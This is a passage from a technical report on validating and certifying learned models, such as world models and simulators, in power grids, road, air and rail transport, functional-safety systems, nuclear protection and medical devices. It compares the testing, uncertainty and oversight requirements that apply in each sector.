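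A utility can check a schedule proposed by a learned model with an ordinary power-flow calculation before using it. This calculation is much easier than finding the schedule, and it lets the utility treat the model's output as a suggestion rather than a final decision. A neural network that screens half a million outages is harder to check this way. Engineers can recalculate the cases it flags as dangerous, but recalculating all the cases it classifies as safe would eliminate the gain in speed.

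#### Stability

Work on learned models for assessing grid stability began before deep learning. In 1989, Louis Wehenkel and colleagues in Belgium proposed training decision trees on simulated faults to judge quickly whether generators would stay synchronized. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so engineers could read the result. Newer methods often use neural networks, which can take in more measurements but which engineers cannot read in the same way.

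Both kinds usually learn from simulations because real instability is rare, and the 1996 outage shows why this is risky. A stability classifier trained in 1995 on thousands of cases simulated with the standard western models would have learned to classify conditions like those of August 10 as stable. It might have scored 99% on new simulated cases and still missed the blackout, because the test labels would have come from the same flawed models. High accuracy on simulated cases shows how well the classifier imitates the simulator, so engineers still have to validate the simulator against recorded disturbances.

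#### Control-room advice

RTE, the French transmission operator, has run a series of competitions in which learned agents keep a simulated grid running. *Winning the L2RPN Challenge* (Yoon et al., 2021) describes the agent that won one of the 2020 contests. The agent acted only when a line was close to overloading, and then changed how substations connected their lines. It chose each new layout by estimating how well the grid would cope after the change.

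These contests use Grid2Op, the same simulator Liu and Tian used in their experiments on cascading failures, so neither measures performance on a real grid.

#### Foundation models

*Foundation Models for the Electric Power Grid* (Hamann et al., 2024) proposes training one large model on data from many grids and adapting it to specific tasks. A utility with few recorded faults could benefit from faults recorded elsewhere. But the model could also rely on an assumption, such as high inertia, that held on the other grids and doesn't hold on the utility's own.

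ERCOT distinguishes between a type of hardware and a particular site, and the same distinction is useful for learned world models. Good results on other grids would show that a model's design can work, as a hardware benchmark does. The utility would still need to test the model on its own grid, with its own equipment and operating rules.

### What operators and regulators ask of AI tools

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (2025), whose co-authors include staff of RTE and the Dutch operator TenneT, is the fullest statement of what grid operators want. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues report that control-room engineers now look for solutions by hand and check them in a simulator, with little help from automated assistants. They propose an assistant that would recommend actions for overloaded lines and learn from the operators' responses. A prototype shows the state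 of the grid, a timeline, alerts and recommendations. In one example, it reports a line at 112% and suggests lowering a generator's output by 3 megawatts.

Advice has to arrive early enough to use. The researchers define the *last time to decide* as:

$$t_{decide} = t_{deadline} - t_{lead}$$

If an overloaded line will disconnect in 10 minutes and a power plant needs 4 minutes to change its output, the operator has 6 minutes to decide. An assistant that takes 5 minutes to find a solution leaves the operator 1 minute to check it.

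Mussi and colleagues conclude from an assessment based on the European Union's checklist for trustworthy AI that such systems must withstand cyberattacks, lost data and errors in their own models. They want monitoring that can detect manipulated inputs, clear warnings to operators, and a way to return to manual control. They also ask for quantitative guarantees of minimum performance in rare situations. This is the most demanding of their requirements, and they don't explain how a developer could meet it. Tests and proofs can provide bounds, but these hold only under assumptions that rare situations tend to violate.

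The paper also criticizes large black-box models. It favors dividing a decision among regional controllers, separating broad goals from detailed actions, or building in safety rules written by people, since each of these makes the system easier to follow. It argues that simple explanations are not enough, because users have to take them on trust, and that operators should be able to explore alternatives and learn where the tool fails. This advice is sensible, but it is based on workshops and argument rather than a trial in a control room, and the paper acknowledges that evidence on how transparency affects operators' performance is limited.

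The requirement that people make the final decision is also hard to satisfy. Mussi and colleagues insist on it, but they note that people who only supervise a machine soon lose concentration and eventually lose their skills. They suggest that the operator instead direct the AI by giving it goals and instructions. This could work for an overload that develops over ten minutes, but not when frequency will reach the limit in four seconds, so protection in that case has to be automatic.

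NERC's and FERC's modelling rules apply regardless of how a developer built a model. A plant owner could in principle submit a neural network as a user-defined model under MOD-032-2, if the planner accepted user-defined models. The standard TOP-010-1(i), which took effect in 2018, required transmission operators to have a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind their real-time assessments and for indicating that quality to the people on shift. A control room that based those assessments on a learned model would have needed the same procedure. None of these rules sets an accuracy requirement for learned models.

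### What carries over to a learned model

Most existing practice still applies if a learned model represents a single device. For example, a neural network that imitates one solar plant takes in the voltage at the plant's connection point and returns the current, just as the manufacturer's encrypted model does. An operator could run the same 50 tests on it, compare it with real hardware, and require new tests whenever the developer retrained it.

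The tests would prove less about the neural network than about a manufacturer's model. The utility Central Maine Power requires an EMT model to represent the inverter's fast inner controls as the real equipment implements them, and some models contain the equipment's own control code. Such a model is a black box to the buyer, but the manufacturer can read it. Because the same code runs in the inverter, there is good reason to expect the model and the inverter to agree in untested situations. There is no such reason with a neural network that learned from recordings of the inverter. The network would also fail NERC's definition of verification, because its parameters don't correspond to any setting in the plant's documents.

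A learned model of a whole grid is much harder to approve than an inverter. An inverter has one connection to the grid, a fixed program and a limited number of operating modes, so a few dozen disturbances can test most of its behavior. A grid of 1,000 lines has 500,501 possible layouts even with no more than two lines out of service. Each layout can occur with countless patterns of demand, weather and generation, and with every action an operator might take, so fifty tests would cover almost none of the possible situations. The utility would have to limit the model to a stated operating domain, choose tests from the situations most likely to cause harm, and report how much of the domain they covered.

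A whole grid also has no hardware benchmark, because a utility cannot cause a blackout to test its model the way a laboratory can repeatedly short-circuit the supply to an inverter. A model of the whole grid has to be tested against recorded disturbances and a validated conventional simulator instead. The 1996 outage showed that such simulators also need regular checks.

The rule for repeating tests would also need to change. ERCOT's rule works because a plant's settings rarely change and the owner knows when they do. On a large grid, some equipment changes almost every week. A utility could not revalidate a learned model after every change, so it would have to decide in advance which changes require revalidation, such as the closure of a large power plant or a fall in inertia below the tested range. Validation every 24 months, the interval in MOD-033-3, is too infrequent to be the only check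 on a model that informs daily decisions. Comparing the model with each recorded disturbance would take little work once the software was in place.

Engineers would also find it harder to repair a learned model after a failure. In 1996, Kosterev and his co-authors could replace the model of the direct-current link, add a missing control system and see what each correction did. With a learned model of the whole grid, they might only have been able to retrain it on the recording. The retrained model might then have reproduced the events of August 10 without anyone knowing whether it had learned the effect of the missing controls or had only fitted that one recording.

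Finally, a supplier may stop supporting a learned model, as some manufacturers have done with their inverter models. A planner who loses an inverter model can use a generic one instead, but there is no generic model of a particular utility's grid. The utility would need to keep its conventional simulator up to date, and keep engineers who know how to use it, for as long as it relied on the learned model.

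## Requirements for road, rail and air transport

A carmaker can drive the same bend in a simulator and on a test track and compare the results, whereas a utility cannot cause a blackout to test its model. Companies already use learned world models in road transport, mostly to test driving software before it is used on public roads. European and UN rules set out how a manufacturer must justify relying on a simulator. In aviation and rail, learned models with any control over safety are much rarer, and many of the rules for them are still proposals.

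### Learned driving simulators

The Waymo World Model adapts Genie 3, Google DeepMind's scene generator, to driving. Genie 3 first learned from a very large and varied collection of videos (Waymo, 2026). Further training taught the new model to produce the camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) that a Waymo car would record. Engineers can choose the car's driving actions, rearrange the road and the other road users, or set the weather and time of day with a written description. They can also supply ordinary dashcam footage, which the model converts into Waymo sensor data.

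Because engineers can control the car's actions in the learned model, they can replay a recorded drive with a different decision. If the car gave way to another vehicle, they can check whether it could safely have gone first. Older simulators that rebuild a scene from recorded images fail when the new route strays too far from the original, because no camera recorded the view from there. The learned model is more flexible because it generates the missing view, but that view is a prediction. If the cameras never recorded the area behind a parked van, the model may generate a plausible scene that leaves out a child who was standing there.

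Waymo reports driving billions of miles in simulation and nearly 200 million autonomously on roads. Its *Simulation City* (2021), which introduced an earlier simulator, lists uses of simulation that include training, preparing for rare events, validating new software and replaying fatal crashes. The 2026 announcement shows the new model generating a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant, but gives no figures on how closely its scenes match real ones.

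A useful figure would compare the software's decisions in real and simulated versions of the same drive. Suppose the car braked hard in 50 of 1,000 recorded drives, and in simulation it brakes hard in 47 of those 50 and in 10 others. The two versions agree in 98.7% of drives, but the simulation fails to reproduce 6% of the drives with hard braking. Waymo may well have such figures internally, and a regulator could ask for them. The generated tornado has no recorded drive to compare with. A crash in it can still lead engineers to a real fault in the software, but a safe run is only weak evidence that the car would handle a real tornado safely.

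The British company Wayve has published more about how its simulator works. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu et al., 2025) describes a model that generates video for up to five camera views at once. Its inputs include the car's speed and steering, the positions of other road users, the weather and the road layout. The researchers score the model on how closely its footage resembles real footage and on whether vehicles appear in the specified positions. Neither score measures whether driving software would behave the same way in the generated scene as in a real one. Wayve announced a larger successor, GAIA-3, in December 2025 and intends it mainly for evaluation.

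In March 2025 Waabi, a Canadian developer of driverless trucks, announced that its simulator was 99.7% realistic, after comparing the paths of real trucks with those of their simulated copies. This comparison is closer to the right kind of evidence, but the figure is the company's own, and a single percentage doesn't show how serious the errors are. If the 0.3% error refers to distance travelled, it comes to 9 centimetres over 30 metres, which is harmless in the middle of a lane but serious if the truck is passing a cyclist with 20 centimetres to spare.

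### How the European Union judges a simulator

In Europe, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for fully automated vehicles, and part of it covers how to assess the credibility of simulations. The assessment defines an "envelope", the range of tests for which the authority will accept simulated evidence. The regulation covers any simulation model, so it applies to learned models even though it does not mention them.

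#### Scope and validation

The manufacturer first describes the *toolchain* (all the simulation tools together) and what it will use them to test. It must also state its assumptions and the known limitations. The assessment must be more thorough when people could be hurt more badly or when the simulated results have more influence on the final system.

The manufacturer then compares simulation with reality. Suggested measures in the regulation include how often a sensor detects an object, how positions and speeds change over time, and when the brakes engage. The regulation sets no threshold for how close the match must be, so the manufacturer chooses one and has to justify it for the purpose of the test. This is sensible, since a parking system and a motorway lorry need different accuracy, but it works only if the authority has people who can recognise a lenient threshold. The authority may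 run physical tests of the complete toolchain but doesn't have to.

Manufacturers can validate the models of the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately or together. In a conventional simulator, separate tests help engineers find the source of an error. If a single model generates the street, the traffic and the sensor readings in one calculation, engineers may only be able to test them together. When the vehicle brakes late in such a test, they may not be able to tell whether the cause was a badly drawn pedestrian or a wrong distance.

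A learned simulator is particularly hard to validate against the clause requiring the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the toolchain to perform "in the same manner" in other scenarios. There is some reason to expect this of a conventional vehicle model, because the same equations of motion apply in the new scenarios. A learned model may behave differently as soon as a scene departs from its training data, as the weather model did when researchers withheld the strongest cyclones from training.

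#### Checking the software and estimating the error

The regulation also requires *verification*, which here means checking that the software correctly implements its mathematical design. The manufacturer looks for programming faults, estimates rounding errors and, where possible, compares results with exact solutions. A learned simulator could pass all these checks and still model friction incorrectly. Two other requirements apply better to learned simulators. The manufacturer must search widely for inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour, and find out which parameters affect the results most. For a network with billions of unlabelled parameters, the second analysis would have to vary the inputs instead, such as speed, rain or the position of a pedestrian.

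The manufacturer then estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, in the parameters and in the structure of the model, and calculates its combined effect on the results. If the three are independent, their standard deviations combine as:

$$\sigma_{total} = \sqrt{\sigma_{input}^2 + \sigma_{parameter}^2 + \sigma_{structure}^2}$$

A car braking from 20 metres per second on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7 needs about 29 metres to stop. An uncertainty of 0.05 in the coefficient changes this by 2.1 metres. If timing errors add 1 metre and two different vehicle models typically disagree by another metre, the combined uncertainty is about 2.5 metres, assuming the errors are independent. A manufacturer that allowed for two standard deviations would count a simulated stop as safe only if the car had at least 5 metres to spare.

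The regulation requires safety margins of this kind but lets the manufacturer decide their size. It also calls for separating uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. With a learned simulator, the structure term is the main difficulty, because comparing several versions of the simulator cannot reveal an error they all share.

#### Records, road tests and reports from service

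Every simulated result used for approval must be traceable to a specific toolchain version, which the manufacturer must store. If the simulator has a random element, the manufacturer must measure how much its results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly. A generative model can meet this rule if its developers save the random seeds and keep the software and hardware fixed, but a customer who rents a model cannot meet it if the vendor can change the model without notice.

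The manufacturer must also explain why it trusts any outside product on which the toolchain relies. For a simulator built on Genie 3, one such product would be a model trained on a vast collection of videos, and it would be hard to say how many of them show a car losing its grip, or whether any show it correctly. The manufacturer records all this in a "simulation handbook", which it maintains for as long as it uses the toolchain and which the authority can audit. The authority may not substitute its own judgement of the simulation staff for the manufacturer's.

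Simulation alone is never enough for approval. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests that fit the vehicle's *operational design domain*, the regulation's term for the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to work. In one test a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h, and in another a dummy cyclist crosses at 15 km/h. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature so that the manufacturer cannot prepare for one known case.

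After approval, the manufacturer has to report serious incidents without delay and show every year that the vehicle's performance on the road matches the earlier assessment. This may be the most valuable requirement for a learned simulator, because each incident gives engineers a new case to replay, and a replay that ends differently from the real event exposes an error in the simulator.

These rules have governed small fleets so far. The EU's small-series scheme limits each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for unlimited numbers, but only of vehicles that park themselves. Their top speed in this mode is 30 km/h, and they must avoid colliding with anything in or crossing their path in the direction of travel. This amending regulation does not change the credibility assessment.

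### The UN regulation and the American position

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The forum adopted two regulations with matching technical requirements because countries belong to two different treaties.

The *global technical regulation* is already in the UN's registry. According to *ADS* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the EU and eleven countries, including the United States, China and Japan, voted for it. It does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. The other text, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, was still a draft in October 2026. The United Nations (2026) received it on 28 July, and a six-month period for objections has to pass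 before it counts as adopted.

A manufacturer must have a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on the road, monitor it in service, and write a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The law firm Sidley Austin notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the regulation relies on this argument instead of a single performance score. A June amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, requires the manufacturer to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

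Assessors also run their own tests to confirm the safety case. An explanatory note that the European Commission proposed in April (also on GlobalAutoRegs) would let them run some of these tests in simulation, if they fall within the toolchain's scope. Simulation is efficient, but a test in the manufacturer's own simulator provides little evidence unless the assessor also repeats a few of the runs on a track.

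Much of the detail is unsettled. The forum's experts were due to discuss a guidance document in September 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). A separate workshop in May considered how to extend the new text on virtual testing to other vehicle rules. It left open how to treat uncertainties, safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills auditors need (GlobalAutoRegs, *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, 2026). Without agreement on these, two authorities could reach opposite conclusions from the same handbook.

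American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal standard sets how well an automated system must drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes those standards, asked for public comments on the draft UN regulation to inform the government's position and any future domestic action (NHTSA, 2026). The United States then voted in favour, which obliges it to consider the regulation but not to adopt it.

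Most of NHTSA's other work concerns older rules and what happens after a crash. *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a review of how 81 existing NHTSA standards apply to unconventional vehicles, especially automated ones. NHTSA is also seeking to renew its crash-reporting requirement for three years, with a lighter burden on companies. An American developer can therefore rely heavily on a learned simulator without federal review of its accuracy, although states such as California have their own permit systems.

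### Building a safety case around a learned simulator

UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in the United States in 2020, is the best-known guide to writing a safety case for an autonomous vehicle. It lists the topics and hazards that the safety case has to address and calls for an independent assessor to check it, but sets no pass marks. Developers can use machine learning if the safety case addresses what could go wrong with it.

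For a learned simulator, the developer might start from a narrow claim: if the car completes a simulated left turn across traffic with 5 metres to spare, it will also complete that turn safely on the road, in daylight and on dry surfaces. The argument would then need several pieces of evidence:

- Paired runs on a track and in the simulator, in which the gap between vehicles never differs by more than the margin.
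- A selection of test cases by someone outside the team that trained the simulator.
- A demonstration that the driving software did not learn in the same simulator, or physical tests that would reveal any fault the two share.
- A rule for withdrawing the claim if experience on the road contradicts it.

UL 4600 handles the last item through *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose the developer claims that the simulated gap is wrong by more than 1 metre in at most 1% of turns. Engineers later replay 1,000 turns from the road and find 24 such errors, rather than the expected maximum of about 10. If the claim were true, 24 or more errors would occur by chance in only about one in 10,000 such reviews. The developer should stop relying on the simulator for left turns, even if no car has crashed.

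This approach suits models that nobody can interpret, because each claim concerns something measurable. Its weakness is that the developer writes the claims, so even a long, well-organised safety case can omit a condition such as wet roads. The independent assessor is meant to notice such omissions, but must do so with little help from the document.

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in December 2024, covers AI inside road vehicles. Older standards already cover electronic faults (ISO 26262) and functions that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that cannot see through fog (ISO 21448). A trained network that misses a pedestrian has no broken part, and no engineer wrote the rule that failed. The specification therefore calls for safety requirements for the AI component, controls on how developers collect and check data, an argument that the remaining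 errors are tolerable, and monitoring after release.

The specification would apply directly to a world model that predicts traffic for a car's planner. It treats a simulator on a company's servers as a development tool, which it covers in its guidance on confidence in such tools. If the simulator also trains the car's software, this distinction matters less, and the developer should check the generated scenes as carefully as recorded ones.

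### Aviation

Engineers must be able to trace each line of conventional aircraft software to the requirement it fulfils. A trained network's parameters are learned from data and can't be traced to individual requirements in this way, so aviation authorities now require much of the evidence to be about the data and the training process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this *learning assurance*.

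#### What EASA asks for

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as part of a team. In November 2025, the agency turned much of it into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with comments open until February 2026. The proposal sets out general requirements for trustworthy AI, and EASA planned another proposal to apply them to individual fields of aviation. Until such rules take effect, applicants must agree on the requirements with EASA for each project.

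The applicant first defines the operating domain for the whole system and for its learned part. The data must cover that domain completely and in realistic proportions, and engineers must be able to trace the data to their source. For example, if a camera system that finds a runway must handle 4 levels of visibility, 3 of light, 5 runway surfaces and 5 approach angles, there are 300 combinations, and a test set with 100 images of each needs 30,000 images. A world model would need far more data, because its inputs are sequences of observations and actions, and the number of combinations multiplies with every step.

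The applicant also has to show how well the model will perform on inputs it has not met, if possible with a numerical limit. For a finished model tested on $n$ independent cases from the operating domain, one such limit holds with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{test error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the second term is 1.2 percentage points, so a model that failed on 0.5% of the test cases could fail on up to 1.7% in service. For large aeroplanes, regulators expect a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No realistic test set could show that the network alone meets that standard, so designers have to make the system tolerate the network's errors, for example by cross-checking the runway's position against another instrument.

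EASA has also published MLEAP, a two-year study in which Airbus Protect and two French partners looked for practical ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives. The need for such a study suggests that much of learning assurance was new to the industry.

EASA is unusual in asking for explanations, and it divides them by who will use them. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need to find out why the model produced an output, and they need recorded data to support that analysis. Pilots and controllers need information they can understand and act on in the time available. How much they need depends on how far they rely on the system. A pilot ten seconds from landing might need to know that the camera system can no longer detect the runway, but would not need a heat map. This division is consistent with the experiments on explanations, in which extra detail did little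 to help people catch a model's mistakes.

#### The industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee in 2019 to produce one for machine learning. The draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), provides guidelines for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that contain machine learning. It covers how developers specify the learned component and its operating domain, manage the data, train and verify the model, and then show that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they tested.

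EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025, and the committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE also lists a supporting analysis of how the standard applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, as a draft due in June 2027. A controller that practises inside a world model usually learns this way, so for now a company that wanted to certify one would have little agreed guidance on the part of the process that depends most on the world model.

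Air traffic management may offer an easier start. Supervisors divide the airspace into sectors and decide when to split or merge them as traffic changes. Mussi and colleagues, some of whom work for the Portuguese air navigation service, report that supervisors have no integrated tool for this decision. They propose an AI system that would predict when a change is needed and then either recommend it or make it. If the system forecasts too little traffic, one controller may end up with too many aircraft. A supervisor has time to see this developing and split the sector, which is an argument for starting with recommendations.

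### Rail

The same researchers worked with the Swiss and German railways on a proposal for dispatching trains. When a train runs late or a track closes, dispatchers change the speed, route or platform of other trains, and each change can delay services far away. A learned model could predict how delays would spread under each option. In one version of the proposal, the AI and the dispatcher suggest solutions and check each other's. In the other, the AI detects problems, decides and acts by itself, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority.

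If the model predicts that holding a local train for two minutes will add four minutes of delay across the network, and it actually adds forty, passengers miss connections, and those stuck in a tunnel in summer may be at risk from the heat. But the mistake should not cause a collision. Before a signal shows green, separate equipment called an *interlocking* checks that the route ahead is free and that no conflicting route is set. If the dispatching system requests two trains on the same section of track, the interlocking blocks the second request.

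In Europe, EN 50129 governs the safety of railway signalling equipment. The supplier has to produce a safety case, which railways required long before carmakers did. The safety case defines the system, describes how the supplier managed quality and safety, gives the technical evidence, and lists the other safety cases it depends on. The software has to meet EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023. The older standard advised against using AI to correct faults in any safety-related software.

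The railway would still have to assess the dispatching system before using it, and in particular show that none of its commands can bypass the interlocking, but it would not have to prove that the forecasts are right. A railway can therefore try a learned model in dispatching much sooner than in signalling or in a driverless train that has to spot people on the track. Interlocking does not detect people, so the train's safety would depend on the learned system itself.

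### Explanation, behaviour or protection

The sectors differ in which kind of assurance carries most of the weight:

| Sector | Explanation of the model | Evidence of its behaviour | Protection against its failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road (EU and UN rules) | Documents on design, assumptions and limits | The main requirement, from simulation, track and road | The vehicle must be able to stop in a safe state |
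| Aviation (EASA proposals) | Required, and adapted to the user | Required, with numerical limits where possible | Monitoring, cross-checks and human action |
| Rail dispatching (proposed use) | Useful to dispatchers | Needed mainly for punctuality | The main safeguard, through the interlocking |

None of these rules requires an explanation of what each number in a latent state means. The European road regulation requires an outline of the software and an explanation of how the developer arrived at the driving logic, which a company could provide without understanding the network. EASA's proposals go further, but they would let developers explain outputs without fully accounting for the internal calculation.

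Protection is the most dependable of the three where engineers can build it. They can do so on rail because the tracks are fixed, a central record shows which sections are occupied, and a train can nearly always reach a safe state by stopping. A car shares the road with people who carry no transmitter and follow no timetable. It can have an emergency brake with its own sensor, but that brake must also recognise a pedestrian, and may do so too late for the car to stop. Road regulators therefore depend more than rail and air regulators on evidence of behaviour, much of which will come from simulators. A published comparison of each simulator with real roads, with errors broken down by weather and type of manoeuvre, would be a modest requirement.

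## Requirements for life-safety systems and laws that span sectors

Railway interlockings, gas alarms and reactor shutdown systems rarely have to intervene, but they must act correctly when danger arises. Engineers call the discipline of building such equipment *functional safety*. Its basic international standard, IEC 61508, limits how often a protective function may fail. A developer using a world model for part of such a function would have to show that the function still met the limit.

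### Safety integrity levels

A *safety function* responds to a specific danger by bringing the equipment to a safe state, for example by closing a valve when hydrogen in a room reaches a set concentration. IEC 61508 grades these functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. A *demand* is an occasion when the function must act. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, distinguishes functions with at most one demand a year from those that act more often or continuously. Engineers rate the first kind by probability of failure per demand and the second by failure rate per hour. The ranges below come from PR electronics, a supplier of industrial electronics.

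| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

For ordinary hardware, engineers can calculate the probability from failure rates. If a relay develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate $\lambda$ and technicians test it at intervals of $T$, a fault stays hidden for half an interval on average, so:

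$$\text{probability of failure on demand} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

At a rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, testing every year (8,760 hours) gives 0.00088, which is within SIL 3. Testing every two years gives 0.0018, which is only SIL 2.

This calculation covers parts that break at random. A SIL claim also needs evidence about the system's architecture and its protection against design mistakes, as the equipment maker ABB points out. A learned model's errors resemble design mistakes. A model that gives wrong results for slow leaks near the ceiling will do so every time, and a yearly test with a fast leak near the floor will never reveal the error.

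### How much testing SIL 3 would take

At SIL 3, a function may fail dangerously at most once in 1,000 demands, according to the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. By the 3/n rule, a developer with no other evidence would need about 3,000 demands without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,740 demands. SIL 4 would take 30,000 demands without a failure. For a function that works continuously, SIL 3 would take 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 years on one machine.

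At one test every ten minutes, a laboratory would finish 3,000 tests in three weeks. But the tests have to resemble the demands that will occur in service, in the right proportions, and the operators of a plant with one leak a year have little idea what those proportions are. The developer would also have to repeat the tests after retraining the model.

Keeping the model out of the safety function is much cheaper. IEC 61508 lets engineers assume a dangerous failure rate no better than $10^{-5}$ per hour, about once in 11 years, for a control system that they did not build to the standard. If a learned controller achieves that rate and a separate SIL 3 function misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the resulting emergencies, an accident should happen at most about once in 11,000 years. This assumes that the controller and the safety function fail independently, and the developer still needs some evidence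 for the controller's failure rate.

### What TR 5469 and TS 22440 propose

Mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it, according to TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety that ISO and IEC published in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

The report gives several reasons why the usual methods fit learned models badly. Engineers normally trace each hazard to a requirement and each requirement to a piece of the design, but a learned model has training data in place of a written specification. They also normally check each safeguard separately, but adding training examples of one type of leak may change the model's response to other leaks too. Tests of ordinary software can follow the structure of its code, which usually mirrors the structure of the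 problem, but a neural network has no such correspondence.

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into levels by their effect on safety. The last column of the table below applies these levels to a model that predicts gas leaks.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to decide automatically | Predicts a leak and closes the valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, unable to decide | Diagnoses faulty gas sensors |
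| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Trains the valve controller |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | Helps engineers design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Gives early warnings that make shutdowns rarer |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Forecasts gas use for purchasing |

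The report also divides the technology into three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III in 2024. A Class III model is therefore acceptable only at level D, where existing standards are enough for any class. Level D is also the only level at which a model may keep learning in service. Deep-learning models will usually fall into Class II or III.

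Under this scheme, engineers could treat a model as Class I if they could explain its behaviour completely. TR 5469 describes this as the harder of two routes. The other is to examine how the model was developed. Engineers list the hazards and check that the data include every hazardous scenario, its reasonable variations, and enough diverse examples of each. They also check that the model's answers stay stable when the input changes in ways that should not matter.

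#### A hydrogen forecaster

A recent design for ships that take on compressed hydrogen shows how hard it can be to assign a level. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) combines two learned models. One estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, and the other forecasts how the gas will spread, with confidence bounds. Conventional fluid simulations take hours, which is too slow for a leak that develops in seconds. An independent emergency shutdown closes the valves when hydrogen reaches 4% of the air, the lowest concentration that can burn.

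The average error in the forecast concentration was about 0.018, while the sensors were precise to 0.01. If these figures are fractions of the air, the error is nearly half of the 4% limit, so operators would need the confidence bounds as well as the forecast. The data came from hydrogen releases in a rectangular channel because the researchers knew of no open data from a ship.

Flehmig and colleagues place their system at level D because the shutdown works without it, but level C seems a better fit. The system is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown, and TR 5469 gives a change in the number of demands on a safety system as its example of level C. A falsely reassuring forecast could lead operators to skip a precaution, and the shutdown would then have to act more often. The forecaster and the shutdown also share sensors, so one faulty sensor could give both wrong readings.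 At level C, the developers would need evidence about the learned models as well as about the valve.

#### The successor

ISO and IEC are replacing the report with a technical specification, TS 22440, which can set requirements. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will contain the requirements, and other parts will contain guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, says the specification covers AI inside safety functions, conventional protection around AI, and AI that helps to design or verify safety functions. It was still a committee draft when Flehmig and colleagues wrote in October 2026, so a supplier cannot yet claim to comply with it.

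### Nuclear protection

A reactor's protection system inserts the control rods when measurements such as pressure or neutron level cross fixed limits. American design criteria require this system to stay fully reliable after any single failure in the plant's control systems. A learned model could therefore advise operators or adjust the plant within limits long before it could replace the protection system.

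Redundancy would not solve the problem. Suppose a protection system has four channels and shuts the reactor down when any two of them signal an emergency. The system then fails only if at least three channels fail together. If each channel independently misses 1 in 100 emergencies, that happens in about 1 in 250,000. If all four channels run the same learned model, and the model misses 1 in 1,000 emergencies, the system fails in at least 1 in 1,000.

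In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They write that the evidence needed depends on the consequences of a failure and how autonomous the AI is, and they advise designing the surrounding system to tolerate the AI's errors. The paper sets out principles and creates no new requirements, including for explanations. In October 2024, the Southwest Research Institute completed a review for the American regulator that looked for gaps in existing guidance. The institute listed periodic testing and monitoring among the areas where the guidance may not fit AI.

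British assessors of protection-system software expect an independent examination of the finished product and evidence that its developers followed excellent practice. The examination can include thousands of randomly chosen test demands, which a learned model could undergo like any other software. Evidence of excellent practice is harder to provide for a learned model, because it normally includes a review of the code against its specification. British regulators do not explicitly require an interpretable model, but their reviewers expect to be able to read the software they approve.

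### Medical devices that predict a patient's course

A model that predicts how a patient's blood pressure will respond to a drug is a world model in the full sense, with treatments as its actions. In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance that follows the V&V 40 standard on the credibility of computer models in medical device applications. It covers models built on physics or physiology but excludes purely data-driven ones, so the FDA's most detailed advice on validating simulations does not apply to most learned world models.

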